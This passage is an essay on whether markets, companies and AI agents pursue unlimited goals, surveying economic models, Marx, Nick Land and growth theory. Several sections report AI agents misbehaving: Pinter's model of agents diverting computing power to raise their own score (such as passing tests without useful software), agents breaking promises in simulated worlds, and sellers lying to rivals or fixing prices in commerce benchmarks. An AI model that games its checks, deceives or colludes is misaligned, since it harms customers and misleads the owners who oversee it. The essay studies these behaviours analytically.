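Here u is the value of an outcome to the user, on a scale from 0 to 1, and U₁ to Uₖ are its values to the k providers. The weights w are never negative and add up to 1. The constant c doesn't change anyone's ranking of the outcomes. Suppose three drug companies each value a treatment at its benefit to the patient, plus 0.3 if it uses the company's own drug. Each drug has one maker, so the average of the three values is the benefit to the patient plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor prescribes. Adding c = −0.1 makes the average match the doctor's preferences exactly, so ε is zero.

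In the simplest version of the market, she tests all the models and then uses only the best one. The argument has five steps.

1. Each company decides how its model will answer, and the doctor picks the model that gives her the best results.
2. Suppose the market has settled, so no company would gain by changing its model alone. Suppose also that the doctor does worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model, by more than 2ε.
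3. Any company could then offer a perfectly aligned model, and she would switch to it. Since no company gains by doing this, each must like the present outcome at least as much as the aligned one.
4. If every company likes the present outcome at least as much, so does any weighted average of them.
5. But one weighted average agrees with the doctor to within ε. It can be wrong by at most ε about each of the two outcomes, so she can't be more than 2ε worse off. This contradicts step 2.

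Collina and colleagues prove similar results for a doctor who consults all the models, but only under extra conditions. For example, a single aligned model must be able to lead her to the best treatment.

The assumption fails when the providers share a bias. If the doctor can also prescribe rest, all three companies lose when she does. The average then adds 0.1 to every drug and nothing to rest. The best constant still leaves an error of 0.05, so under the theorem she could end up 0.1 worse off. The gap would grow if the companies cared more about their drugs. Adding a fourth drug company wouldn't remove the bias, because it wouldn't favour rest either.

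It fails more badly when the providers care only about the sale. In El and Zou's sales test, one pitch wins whenever the other loses, so an average of the two sellers' interests doesn't reflect whether the product is any good. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the customer in this case, because competition can cancel out differing biases but can't create a concern for the customer that no seller has.

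The doctor also has to know how well each model would serve her, which El and Zou's customers could not learn from a pitch. Step 3 applies to one company changing course alone, not to companies that have agreed to keep all their models equally bad.

Collina and colleagues tested the assumption by writing 100 versions of a prompt for judging moral scenarios. The best weighted mix of the 100 had about 52% less squared error than the best single version. For film ratings, the reduction was about 71%. Mixes of nine language models also came closer to individual people's answers in opinion surveys than any single model did.

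These results support the basic idea, but the theorem depends on the largest error across outcomes, while the tests measure an average. Rewording a prompt also tends to produce scattered errors that cancel easily, but rival companies that all earn more when customers spend more are more likely to share an error.

### How prices can restrain an AI agent, and when they fail

Competition for workers may also restrain an AI agent that pursues a goal its owner doesn't share. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which each company gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing power. The agent can use it for the company's work or divert it to raise a score of its own. For example, a coding agent might work on passing its tests without producing software that does what the company needs. The owner knows about the diversion but can't directly control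 it.

The agent values both profit and the score. It diverts computing power up to the point where the next unit would be worth the same to it in either use:

m × extra profit from one more useful unit = ψ / (b₀ + b)

On the left, m is the share of profit people can expect to keep after a possible disaster. On the right, b is the amount of diverted computing power, ψ is the weight the agent gives its score, and b₀ sets how quickly the score becomes harder to raise.

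If all agents divert more computing, companies have less useful AI to combine with human work, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages and scarcer AI make the next unit of useful computing more profitable, so each agent gives up more profit by diverting it. Pinter calls this price discipline. It works only because the agent puts some value on profit, so an agent that cared only about its score would ignore it.

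The risk of a shared disaster works against this discipline. In the model, diversion raises the chance of a loss that hits all companies at once, for example through a system they all rely on. The loss destroys income but leaves the agent's score intact. So when agents expect a disaster, they value profit less relative to the score and divert more, which makes the disaster more likely. No single agent can change the risk noticeably, so each takes it as given.

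This feedback can produce two stable outcomes in the same economy. In Pinter's illustration, agents divert about 3% of computing power in the low-diversion outcome and 87% in the high-diversion outcome. A third solution, at about 35%, is unstable because small errors in what agents expect would move the economy away from it. His values imply a chance of disaster of about 14% in the low-diversion outcome, where people can expect to keep 86% of income. In the high-diversion outcome, disaster is almost certain and people can expect to keep about 2%. The next unit of useful computing would add about five times as much profit there, which strengthens price discipline. But people can expect to keep only about a fortieth as large a share of that profit, so the score still outweighs it.

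Pinter chose these numbers to show that two outcomes are possible, and they include a disaster that destroys 99% of output. For more plausible values, he asked four AI models for three assessments each. Their central estimates gave a single outcome, with 1 to 7% of computing power diverted and a 0.1 to 1.3% chance of disaster. This result is also an illustration, since no one has measured these quantities. The low diversion comes mostly from the AI models' estimates of how much agents would divert if there were no risk of disaster, and the feedback added at most 0.13 percentage points. One pessimistic combination of values within the range of a single assessment made several outcomes possible again.

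The model's agents have the same goals in the low-diversion outcome as in the high-diversion one, so good behaviour in a calm economy doesn't show that their goals are harmless. Owners can reduce diversion by paying for checks such as hidden tests. In the model, moving a little money from computing power to checks makes people better off. Adding checks without cutting computing power may not, because it also raises wages and makes useful work less profitable.

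### Agents with no economic instructions

Pinter gives his agents their goals. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) studied what agents do in a world with work and scarcity when the experimenter suggests no economic strategy. They ran 24 small worlds, each with six agents built on GPT or DeepSeek models, for up to 25 simulated days.

Each agent started with 38 units of energy. It used 3 a day to stay in the world and 0.08 each time it called its language model, and an agent with no energy left was removed. Each day there were three cybersecurity puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units to the agents that solved them. The agents could send messages, vote, stand for office and give energy to one another. Most had an instruction to survive, but no rule required them to cooperate, keep promises, share or exploit anyone.

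In a separate world without puzzles, the agents exchanged 83 messages and chose leaders but never gave each other any energy. In the 12 main worlds with puzzles, they made 86 transfers, though two of those worlds had none. Many of the transfers were closer to help than to trade. In 32 cases, the recipient had too little energy to cover the next day's charge, and the transfer gave it enough. The world without puzzles is a single run, so it is weak evidence that work is what starts an economy.

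The rules about who hands out work had a clearer effect. In half of the main worlds, the agents elected a leader who assigned the puzzles. In the other half, they elected a leader in the same way, but the program assigned the puzzles at random. Leaders with real control gave themselves more work, and inequality in work and energy was higher. But fewer days passed with no work assigned, and the longest stretch any agent went without work was shorter. One candidate promised another agent a puzzle in return for its support, won, gave the work to three others, and later admitted breaking its promise.

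Zhang and Shang then ran four worlds in which agents could see their energy level but didn't need energy to continue. Transfers fell from 41 in the matching worlds to one. Almost all of the drop was in the two GPT worlds, because the DeepSeek agents had made hardly any transfers in the matching worlds. Agents still competed for work, with 89 contested elections and 36 promises of access to puzzles.

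It is hard to tell from that last result whether the agents sought more energy for its own sake, because the puzzles were still the main thing to do and still gave a visible reward. The main worlds can't settle the question either, because the agents as a group never had enough energy. Keeping six agents going for 25 days would have taken 450 units in daily charges alone, but they started with 228 between them and earned about 79 per world. To test whether agents stop seeking energy once they have enough, an experimenter would have to give them enough to last the whole run.

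### Simulated shops and coffee traders

Companies are more likely to use AI agents to run a business than to put them in a world where they must survive. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock and setting prices. Each step is easy, but the agents of early 2025 often performed worse as a run went on. A later version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several agents' machines at the same location, where the agents compete for customers for a simulated year. Each agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day.

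These sellers have a reason to collude. Suppose four machines sell 100 drinks a day between them, each drink costs the sellers $1, and customers will pay up to $2.50. The sellers share $10 a day in profit if they undercut each other until the price is $1.10, but $150 if they all agree to charge $2.50. An instruction to make a profit therefore encourages them to fix prices unless something else rules it out.

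*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examines 2,583 emails that such sellers sent one another in 20 runs with 13 models. Their instructions were to run the business profitably and included no guidance on how to behave. The researchers checked 52 archived sets of instructions and found no terms about deception or collusion. A seller that lies to a rival or proposes a price agreement in this market has therefore been neither told to do so nor told not to, so it may be choosing its own means to a goal that someone else gave it.

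An agent could follow the instruction to run its business profitably by making one dollar of profit over the year. But the benchmark ranks agents by total profit, which has no upper limit. If companies buy the top-ranked model, they will select for the highest profit.

In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six agents run two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 simulated days, and each is told to maximize its own net income, with no limit. The researchers put pressure on both roasters by giving them the same finite revenue target. The pressure at Wells Fargo also came from a finite target. The researchers also changed the model that ran the rival roaster, and whether misconduct followed depended on both the model that made a proposal and the model that received it. A price agreement needs two willing sellers, so an agent that refuses can protect customers even when its rival would have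 agreed.

### Where the unlimited goal comes from

In these cases, the push for more could come from the agents themselves, their instructions, or the rule that determines which agents succeed.

| Case | What pushes for more | What could restrain it |
|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | The selection rule; the prompt asks for one accurate pitch | Judges who compare the pitch with the facts |
| Collina and colleagues | The providers' preferences, which the theorem takes as given | A user who can test every model |
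| Pinter | The agent's score, by assumption | Prices, as long as disaster is unlikely, and hidden tests |
| Zhang and Shang | Mainly the need for energy, which the rules of the world create | Enough energy, though nobody tested this |
| Vending-Bench Arena | The ranking by total profit; the prompt asks only for a profitable business | Limits on conduct in the prompt |
| *CoffeeBench* | The instruction to maximize net income | A trading partner that refuses |

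None of these cases shows an agent turning a limited goal into an unlimited one by itself. Pinter's agents come closest, but he gave them their score to study its effects. There is better evidence that selection can change how agents behave. El and Zou's models had a finite task and were told to be accurate, but most still became somewhat less accurate when the audience's choices decided what they learned.

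A selection rule can also undo a limit written into agents' instructions. Suppose a shop owner tells ten agents to each stop selling once they have made $100 that day. Nine stop at $100, and one misreads the instruction and makes $130. If the owner replaces the other nine with copies of the one that made the most money, all ten now ignore the limit. The owner may not notice that choosing agents by how much they make favors those that go over $100.

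## Whether capital accumulation has a stopping point

Critics and admirers of capital accumulation, the reinvestment of profit, often say that it has no end. They might mean that owners will always want more, or they might mean that nothing will ever stop the growth, which is a much bigger claim. Growth could stop even if owners still wanted more.

### Trade that ends where it can start again

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx contrasts two kinds of trade. A peasant sells corn for £3 and uses the money to buy clothes. A merchant buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. Marx writes the peasant's trade as C–M–C (commodity, money, commodity) and the merchant's as M–C–M′, where M′ is the original money plus a gain.

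A peasant who sells corn to buy clothes ends up with something he can wear, so the trade makes sense even if the corn and the clothes are worth the same. He can stop once he has the clothes he needs. A merchant starts and ends with money, so his trade is pointless unless he ends with more of it. If he turns £100 into £110, he can trade with the £110 as he did with the £100, and he has the same reason to increase it. Marx concludes that the circulation of capital "has therefore no limits". He finds a similar distinction in Aristotle, who thought that running a household takes only a certain amount of goods, while the art of making money has no limit.

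Marx describes capital as the active party. The merchant's £100 becomes cotton and then £110, but it remains one growing sum throughout. Money can't plan, so an owner has to. Marx calls the capitalist "capital personified", meaning that the owner makes the plans but gets the aim from this circuit. If the merchant dies, his daughter or a hired manager can run the same circuit with the same aim. In a company, the managers run it with the residual claimants' money.

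Part of the argument is true by definition, because Marx counts a person as a capitalist only so far as he seeks more and more wealth. A merchant who spends his gain on a country house is therefore no counterexample, since he has stopped acting as a capitalist with that money. But his choice determines how much his capital grows. At a return of 10% a year, £100 becomes about £11,700 after fifty years if he reinvests every gain, and about £1,150 if he reinvests half. If he reinvests nothing, it stays at £100. In a later chapter, Marx adds that competition forces capitalists to expand just to keep what they have. That pressure is strong in some industries and weak in others, as the concrete and ice plants showed.

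Many large companies pay out most of their profit. *Profits Without Prosperity* (2014), by the economist William Lazonick, found that 449 large American companies spent 54% of their earnings from 2003 to 2012 on buying back their own shares and 37% on dividends. Earnings are what is left after a company has paid for research and allowed for worn-out equipment, so the companies could still improve their methods. Their shareholders could invest the money in other companies or spend it, so accumulation continued only as far as they chose to reinvest.

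### A loop that feeds itself

Nick Land, a British philosopher whose later politics belong to the authoritarian far right, gives the owners' choices almost no weight in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017). Accelerationists like him want to push capitalism's upheavals further instead of resisting them.

Land distinguishes negative feedback, which keeps a system near one state as a thermostat does, from positive feedback, which drives it further away, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows to a howl. He thinks capitalism runs on positive feedback. Commerce pays for industry, industry gives merchants more to sell, and the loop grows for no purpose except to grow. Land calls mankind its "temporary host, not its master", meaning that people carry the process for now, but it might one day continue without them.

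A feedback loop can stop growing because it reaches a limit, as a howling microphone does at its amplifier's maximum, or because each round adds less than the one before. Suppose £100 spent on railways leads to another £90 of investment, which leads to another £81, and so on. Total investment levels off at £1,000. If every £100 leads to another £110, the total grows without limit. Land's account works only if each round keeps leading to enough new investment as capitalism grows, and he offers no figures for this.

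Land also identifies capitalism with artificial intelligence. In *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he told a conference that this one question had guided his interests for twenty years. "Teleological" means that he identifies the two by the end they are heading towards. His argument, pieced together from several of his texts, has four premises.

1. Accumulation moves resources out of immediate consumption and into better means of production. A fisherman, for example, catches nothing for a week while he makes a net, and then catches more than before.
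2. Economic growth and technical progress are therefore a single process, and we can separate them only in name.
3. This process organizes itself with nobody in charge, as some AI systems do when researchers connect many simple parts.
4. The histories of capitalism and of AI are converging on the same point, a machine intelligence beyond human control.

Land concludes that capitalism and artificial intelligence are the same thing. His premises about investment and technology come from the opening of Urbanomic's *Teleoplexy*, an essay that draws on the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk. They describe investment reasonably well. The premise about self-organization proves little, because ant colonies organize themselves too. The convergence is a forecast, and Land posed it as a question in the 2014 talk.

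The blogger thedangerousmaybe, in *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether Land's equation of capitalism with AI is a definition or a claim that experience has to confirm. The blogger suggests that the arrival of a superintelligence would show that it was always true by definition. A reader objected in the comments that capitalism contains tendencies towards something like AI, but that a tendency isn't a hidden identity. The reader has the better argument, because capitalism can produce something, as it did railways, without having been identical to it from the beginning.

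In *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO FOR AN ACCELERATIONIST POLITICS* (2013), Williams and Srnicek deny that technology and capital have to go together. They want faster technical progress and call for "an alternative modernity that neoliberalism is inherently unable to generate". According to *Critique of Accelerationism*, left-accelerationists like them would keep the infrastructure capitalism has built and use it for everyone's benefit. That paper compares them with the Italian theorist Franco Berardi, who thinks acceleration by itself only makes capital more powerful.

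Land replies that the distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration is "wholly artificial". He argues that anything that can keep speeding up society is capital by its nature. This definition makes his claim impossible to test. The Soviet Union industrialized very quickly from the late 1920s without private owners or a stock market. If Soviet planning counts as capital because it was fast, the word has little to do with markets and profit. Otherwise, a country can have rapid accumulation without capitalism, at least for a few decades.

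The philosopher Linartas Tuomas (2022), in *Akseleracijos ekstazė* ("The Ecstasy of Acceleration"), argues that Land overlooks the negative feedback in capitalism itself. Governments have brought back strict borders, and growth damages the climate on which further growth depends. Even Bitcoin, which Land admires as money that needs no institutions, uses a great deal of electricity. Capital also still needs human workers, who can strike. Tuomas's claim in early 2022 that the idea of a technological singularity had faded dated quickly. The point about labour matters most to whether accumulation has a stopping point, because it would no longer hold if machines could do the work.

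In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Land accepts that capital depends on politics. He says that property rights are a permission that a political authority grants, and that a theory of capitalism has to explain how capital can defend itself. He had already written, in an early book quoted in Lyddon's *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, that capitalism has never existed as an achieved system because politics has always restrained competition. If a government can stop the loop by withdrawing property rights, the loop is much less independent of people than "temporary host" suggests. Land's interviewer, Lê, holds that politics can't really threaten capitalism. Lê also says that competition compels producers to reinvest "the vast bulk of their profits", but that doesn't fit Lazonick's figures.

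### The economy as an energy-hungry superorganism

In *Economics for the Future* (2020), Nate Hagens argues that people still seek the feelings that rewarded their ancestors, but now do so by working together in companies and nations to earn a financial surplus. Earning it takes energy, most of which comes from fossil fuels. Hagens calls the growing world economy that results a mindless, energy-hungry superorganism, the biological term for a group, such as an ant colony, that behaves like one animal.

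Hagens's evidence is the close historical link between world output and energy use, and the amount of work fuel does. A barrel of oil can do about 1,700 kilowatt-hours of work, and a labourer does about 0.6 in a day. The barrel can therefore do as much work as a labourer does in some 2,800 working days, or more than eleven years. He reduces this to about four and a half years because people turn energy into useful work more efficiently than machines do.

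The main objection is that output can grow faster than energy use, or even when energy use doesn't grow. Britain uses much less energy than in 2000 and has a larger economy, although it also imports more goods that took energy to make elsewhere. World output has more than doubled since 1990, while energy use has risen by roughly three quarters. Each dollar of output therefore takes less energy, but total energy use, which is what matters for the climate, is still rising.

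The link also doesn't show that the economy aims at using energy. A factory owner who finds a way to make the same goods with half the electricity keeps the money she saves. Hagens could answer that she will spend it on something else that takes energy. But a high enough tax on energy could reverse the trend even if every company still sought maximum profit. Hagens also doesn't expect the growth to last. He thinks the gap between financial claims and physical resources is widening and that a painful correction will follow.

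### Two economies that look the same today

Growth theory can say more exactly when accumulation stops. In the model that Robert Solow published in 1956, people save a fixed share of output and invest it, while part of the existing capital wears out. Write k for the amount of capital per worker. Suppose output per worker is k^(1/3), people save 30% of it, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Then

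yearly change in k = 0.30 × k^(1/3) − 0.05 × k

The exponent of 1/3 means that returns diminish. Doubling a worker's output takes eight times as much capital, so eight times as much wears out.

| Capital per worker (k) | Output | Invested | Worn out | Change in k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.05 | +0.25 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| 14.7 | 2.45 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 27 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 1.35 | −0.45 |

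At k = 14.7, all investment goes into replacing what wears out, so accumulation stops. It stops without anyone deciding that this is enough; people still save 30% of their income and would like more. If they saved 40%, k would rise to about 22.6 and stop there.

If capital can replace labour, so that output is 0.25k, doubling the capital doubles the output. People invest 0.30 × 0.25k, or 0.075k, and 0.05k wears out, so capital grows by 2.5% a year without end. At k = 8, this economy also produces 2.00, invests 0.60 and loses 0.40, so the two economies are equally rich and growing equally fast. A century later, k would be about 14.4 in the first and 94 in the second. Past growth alone is therefore poor evidence that accumulation has no stopping point.

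*The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), by William Easterly and Stanley Fischer, attributes the slowdown in Soviet growth after 1950 to falling returns on capital. Planners kept building factories, but each new one added less output because machines were a poor substitute for workers.

Rich market economies have kept growing for two centuries because, in Solow's explanation, people keep finding better methods. If a discovery raises output by 10% at every level of capital, the stopping point moves from 14.7 to about 17, and accumulation resumes until it reaches that level. Continued accumulation therefore depends on new ideas. Land could answer that profits pay for research, so ideas are part of the loop. But the returns to research have fallen too. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than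 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

### What AI labour would change

Returns fall in Solow's economy because the number of workers stays the same while equipment piles up around them. A company can order more machines, but it can't order more people. AI labour would remove this difference, since a company could buy it with the same money that buys equipment:

output = equipment^(1/3) × (people + AI labour)^(2/3)

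Suppose the number of people is 1 and one unit of capital buys enough AI labour to do a third of a person's work. As capital grows, people become a tiny part of the workforce. Companies then do best by putting about two units of capital into AI labour for each unit they put into equipment. Doubling both doubles output, so output is roughly 0.25k, where k is total capital, as in the economy where capital accumulation never stops.

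The price of AI labour matters as much as its ability. If a unit of capital does only a tenth of a person's work, output per unit of capital falls towards 0.11. Investing 30% of that adds about 0.034, less than the 0.05 that wears out, so accumulation stops near k = 22. In this example, accumulation would still stop if AI could do every job but cost too much to build and run. The example leaves out that AI that does research could also speed up the discovery of better methods.

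Capital accumulation has no stopping point in Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), a paper about AI that can do all economically valuable work. Growth eventually comes from adding computing power, and workers' share of income falls towards zero. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh find that wages may rise forever if harder tasks always remain for people, but collapse if machines take over every task. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu review the arguments in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) and find very fast growth plausible, but think high confidence in it is unwarranted. William Nordhaus looked for signs of such an acceleration in economic statistics and concluded in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) that it was not near. His data predate the current generation of AI models, so they are weak evidence about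 what these models will do.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that an economy's growth can be limited by whatever is essential and hard to improve, however good the economy becomes at everything else. Suppose robots can build any number of houses, but the law requires a human inspector to approve each one. If the inspectors can approve only 10,000 houses a year, people can move into only 10,000 new houses a year, even with a hundred times as many robots.

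Natural resources are another possible bottleneck. AI labour needs chips, buildings and electricity, even if capital favours software because physical products bring labour, fixed costs and problems of scale. McKenzie Wark attributes that view to the 2025 book *Exocapitalism: Economies with Absolutely No Limits* in a September 2026 review for e-flux. If land, minerals and other inputs that nobody can make more of account for 5% of production, output becomes 0.25 × k^0.95. Accumulation stops again, but only when k reaches about 3,300 and output is more than 200 times the level at which Solow's economy stopped. This limit would make little practical difference for a long time, but it would come much sooner if each unit of output needed a fixed amount of a scarce mineral and nobody found a substitute.

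### Growth because people keep wanting things

Most economists explain growth without assuming that capital has an aim. People want better food, then a bigger home, then a cure for the disease that killed their parents. They invest now so that they or their children can consume more later. On this view, the merchant's trades are a stage in many more trades that, like the peasant's, end in use. Growth continues because people find new wants once they have satisfied the old ones.

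The split of output between consumption and investment is better evidence than growth, which both readings predict. If accumulation were the aim, we would expect a growing share of output to go into making more capital, leaving a smaller share for consumption. Households in the United States consume about two thirds of output, a larger share than in the 1960s, which favours the wants reading. In China, households consume only about two fifths, and about the same share goes to investment. A country can go far towards accumulation for its own sake, but in China government policy caused much of this.

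Falling working hours are also some evidence that capital accumulation has limits. Michael Huberman and Chris Minns estimate in *The Times They Are Not Changin'* (2007) that full-time workers in the countries they studied worked roughly 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and fewer than 2,000 by 2000. People took part of the gain from higher productivity as free time, although working the old hours would have produced more. If people served only as a means to accumulation, we would not expect their hours to fall unless shorter hours made them more productive or they forced employers to accept them. Both happened to some extent, which weakens this evidence.

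Companies may also create the wants they satisfy, as John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958). If so, people could keep wanting more only because sellers need them to. Leonardo Bursztyn and Davide Cantoni tested part of this in *A Tear in the Iron Curtain* (2016). Before 1990, some parts of East Germany could receive West German television, with its advertisements, while terrain blocked the signal in others. After reunification, people from the areas with reception bought more of the kinds of goods that had been heavily advertised, but they didn't consume noticeably more in total. At least in this unusual case, advertising changed what people wanted without making them want more.

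AI labour could separate the two readings more clearly. People's wants affect production only if they can pay for what they want. If wages collapsed, as in one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, spending by capital owners would matter most. Suppose these owners consumed 10% of output in the economy that produces 0.25k and reinvested the rest. Capital would grow by 0.90 × 25% − 5%, or 17.5% a year. If they consumed more than 80%, the economy would shrink. The test would be what owners did once they had more than they could use. If they left that decision to companies that trade with one another without human involvement, output could keep growing even if no person wanted more.

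## Whether a company or a market has a single goal

If output kept growing after people stopped wanting more, the economy might seem to have a goal of its own. A paperclip maximizer has a goal because it can compare any two futures by counting the paperclips in each. To have a goal in this sense, a company or a market would also need some measure for comparing futures.

### What having one goal requires

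In decision theory, a system maximizes a single thing only if its preferences are complete and consistent. They are complete if the system ranks any two options, either one above the other or both as equal, and consistent if they never run in a circle. Suppose a company would pay £1,000 to move its head office from Leeds to York, another £1,000 to move it from York to Hull, and another £1,000 to move it back to Leeds. Its preferences run in a circle, and each round trip costs £3,000 and leaves the office where it started.

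Gaps cause a less obvious problem. Suppose all the directors prefer York to Leeds but can't agree about Hull, so they would never move between Hull and either city. If we treated these deadlocks as ties, Hull would score the same as both Leeds and York, so Leeds and York would have equal scores even though the directors prefer York. When the list of options is finite and there are no circles or gaps, we can give every option a number so that the system always picks the highest-numbered option available. Economists call these numbers a utility function.

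A company with several aims can pass this test. If it always counts £2 of revenue as worth £1 of profit, it combines the two into a single score. Stross's remark that corporations have multiple agendas therefore doesn't settle the question. Nor does the evidence that companies miss profitable opportunities, since a system can pursue one goal badly. It is harder to attribute a single goal to a company when how much of one aim it would trade for another depends on who owns it or how it takes a vote.

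### Three directors and one proposal

Suppose three directors agree to approve a project only if it is both profitable and lawful.

| Director | Is it profitable? | Is it lawful? | Do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the board has found the project profitable and lawful and then rejected it, against its own rule. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003). It generalizes a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had described in courts with several judges.

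If each director answered the first two questions by tossing a coin, the board would contradict itself in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9% of the time. Real directors agree more often than they would by chance. If they can be lined up so that the yes votes on every question are all at one end, the majority always shares the middle director's view and can't be inconsistent.

The board can restore consistency by letting the first two votes decide the third. The project then goes ahead, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. It could instead keep its rejection and reverse one of its findings, for example by declaring the project unlawful when most directors think it is lawful.

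Pettit gives a starker example, in which three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They should do so if the danger is serious, the equipment works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the purchase. But two of the three workers accept each condition, so if they vote on the conditions separately, the company will buy the equipment against the wishes of all three.

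Pettit and Christian List, also a philosopher, proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can guarantee consistent answers to connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent views the members might hold, counts every member equally and decides every question in the same way. Their book *Group Agency* (2011) argues that a group can still be consistent if it gives up one of these conditions, usually by letting its answers to some questions settle others. Pettit thinks any group with a purpose is under great pressure to do this. A political party that promised in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence would be ridiculed if it let a free vote in September commit it to spending more on everything else.

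List and Pettit consider such a group an agent in its own right, because nobody can infer its decisions from its members' views. List (2021) discusses companies, courts and states of this kind alongside AI systems. To stay consistent, the group sometimes has to overrule its members. Under the rule above, a board that votes on each condition separately is never more cautious than one that votes on the project directly, since any majority for the project is also a majority for both conditions. Large companies often go further by leaving the first condition to accountants and the second to lawyers.

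Other writers dispute the inference that a group with consistent procedures is an agent. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, argue that List and Pettit's conditions don't naturally describe how groups work. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports what it describes as a first empirical test, which found no gap between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concludes that the dilemma concerns how to design institutions, not whether groups have minds.

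Even if List and Pettit are right, being an agent doesn't make a company a profit maximizer. A board that consistently refuses unlawful projects or stops at a profit of 100 million is just as much an agent as one that always seeks more profit.

### The company as a web of contracts

In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling denied that a company has goals at all. They described it as a legal fiction that connects contracts among owners, managers, workers, lenders, suppliers and customers. In their view, a company's behaviour, like a market's, results from these people's conflicting aims coming into balance. They noted that people often make the mistake of treating organizations as persons but rarely make it with the wheat market. They therefore thought it seriously misleading to ask what a company's objective should be or whether it has social responsibilities.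 David Gindis's *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition* traces the definition partly to the politics of early and mid-1970s America.

Jensen and Meckling assumed that each individual maximizes something, and their theory explains why the company then doesn't. Suppose a manager values a £100,000 refurbishment of her office at £70,000. If she owns the whole company, she won't do it. If she owns 60% of the shares, she bears only £60,000 of the cost, so she goes ahead and the company is worth £100,000 less. The other owners can pay auditors to watch her, or she can sign a contract that forbids such spending, but both cost money and neither works perfectly. Jensen and Meckling call the total of these costs and the remaining loss "agency costs".

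The example also shows that the trade-off between a company's aims, here profit and the manager's comfort, can change without anyone changing their mind about what they want. At 60% ownership, the manager will spend £1 of company money on anything worth more than 60p to her. If she sells shares until she owns 20%, she will spend it on anything worth more than 20p.

The two views are partly compatible, because contracts can set up a procedure for making consistent decisions. Wells Fargo fits parts of both. Its sales goals remained after the employees who worked under them had left, as a group agent's goals would, but those employees were protecting their own pay and jobs.

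### A market of random traders

A market is less like an agent than a company is. According to *Collective Wisdom*, a group needs a procedure for forming joint judgments, such as a vote or a deliberation, which a random crowd of pedestrians lacks. A market has prices, and its results can look planned, but buyers and sellers never vote on what it should do.

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. The programs traded in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer. The only restriction was that programs could not buy a good for more than it was worth to them or sell it for less than it cost them. This was enough to bring efficiency close to 100%. LiCalzi and colleagues note that people in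 laboratory markets reach similar levels.

Efficiency here means the total gain from trade as a share of the largest possible gain. Suppose three buyers value a good at £10, £8 and £4, and three sellers have costs of £2, £5 and £9. The gain is largest when the two buyers with the highest values trade with the two sellers with the lowest costs, which gives (10 + 8) − (2 + 5) = £11. If the £4 buyer trades with the £2 seller, and the £10 buyer with the £5 seller, the £8 buyer can't trade profitably with the remaining £9 seller. The total gain is £7, or 64% of the maximum. But a buyer who can't bid above £4 will usually be outbid. Without that limit, she might pay £9.50 to the £9 seller, a trade that destroys £5 of value.

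Critics object that the limit makes the traders partly intelligent, since never accepting a loss is already a sensible rule. Real buyers also often have more money than the good is worth to them, so their budgets wouldn't stop them from overpaying. Critics also dispute the claim that simulated prices settle near the level that theory predicts. These objections weaken the idea that a market can replace its traders' judgment, but not the finding that random bids can produce an efficient result.

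The experiment shows that a market can be an optimizer even if no trader intends it to be. But the gains it increases have a limit. Once they reach £11 in the example, nobody left in the market can make a profitable trade, so trading stops and resumes only if people's wants, costs or possessions change.

### Why efficiency is not a goal

The economist Takashi Negishi gave the best argument for crediting a market with a goal. In 1960 he showed that, under standard assumptions, a competitive market in equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utility. The weights depend on who owns what. In the simplest case, Ann owns 90 tonnes of grain, Ben owns 10, and each person's utility is the logarithm of the grain they eat. The outcome then maximizes

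0.9 × log(Ann's grain) + 0.1 × log(Ben's grain)

If a court orders Ann to give Ben half her grain, the weights become 0.45 and 0.55. The market now maximizes something different, although neither person's tastes have changed. A paperclip maximizer's goal, by contrast, would stay the same if it lost half its steel.

Even if who owns what stays fixed, the market as a whole need not choose as one person would. Suppose a baker owns 60 loaves and always eats three loaves with one cheese, while a dairy farmer owns 60 cheeses and always eats three cheeses with one loaf. They try to buy the following amounts at each set of prices.

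| Price of a loaf | Price of a cheese | Baker wants | Farmer wants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | £1 | 45 loaves, 15 cheeses | 15 loaves, 45 cheeses | 60 loaves, 60 cheeses |
| £3 | £1 | 54 loaves, 18 cheeses | 10 loaves, 30 cheeses | 64 loaves, 48 cheeses |

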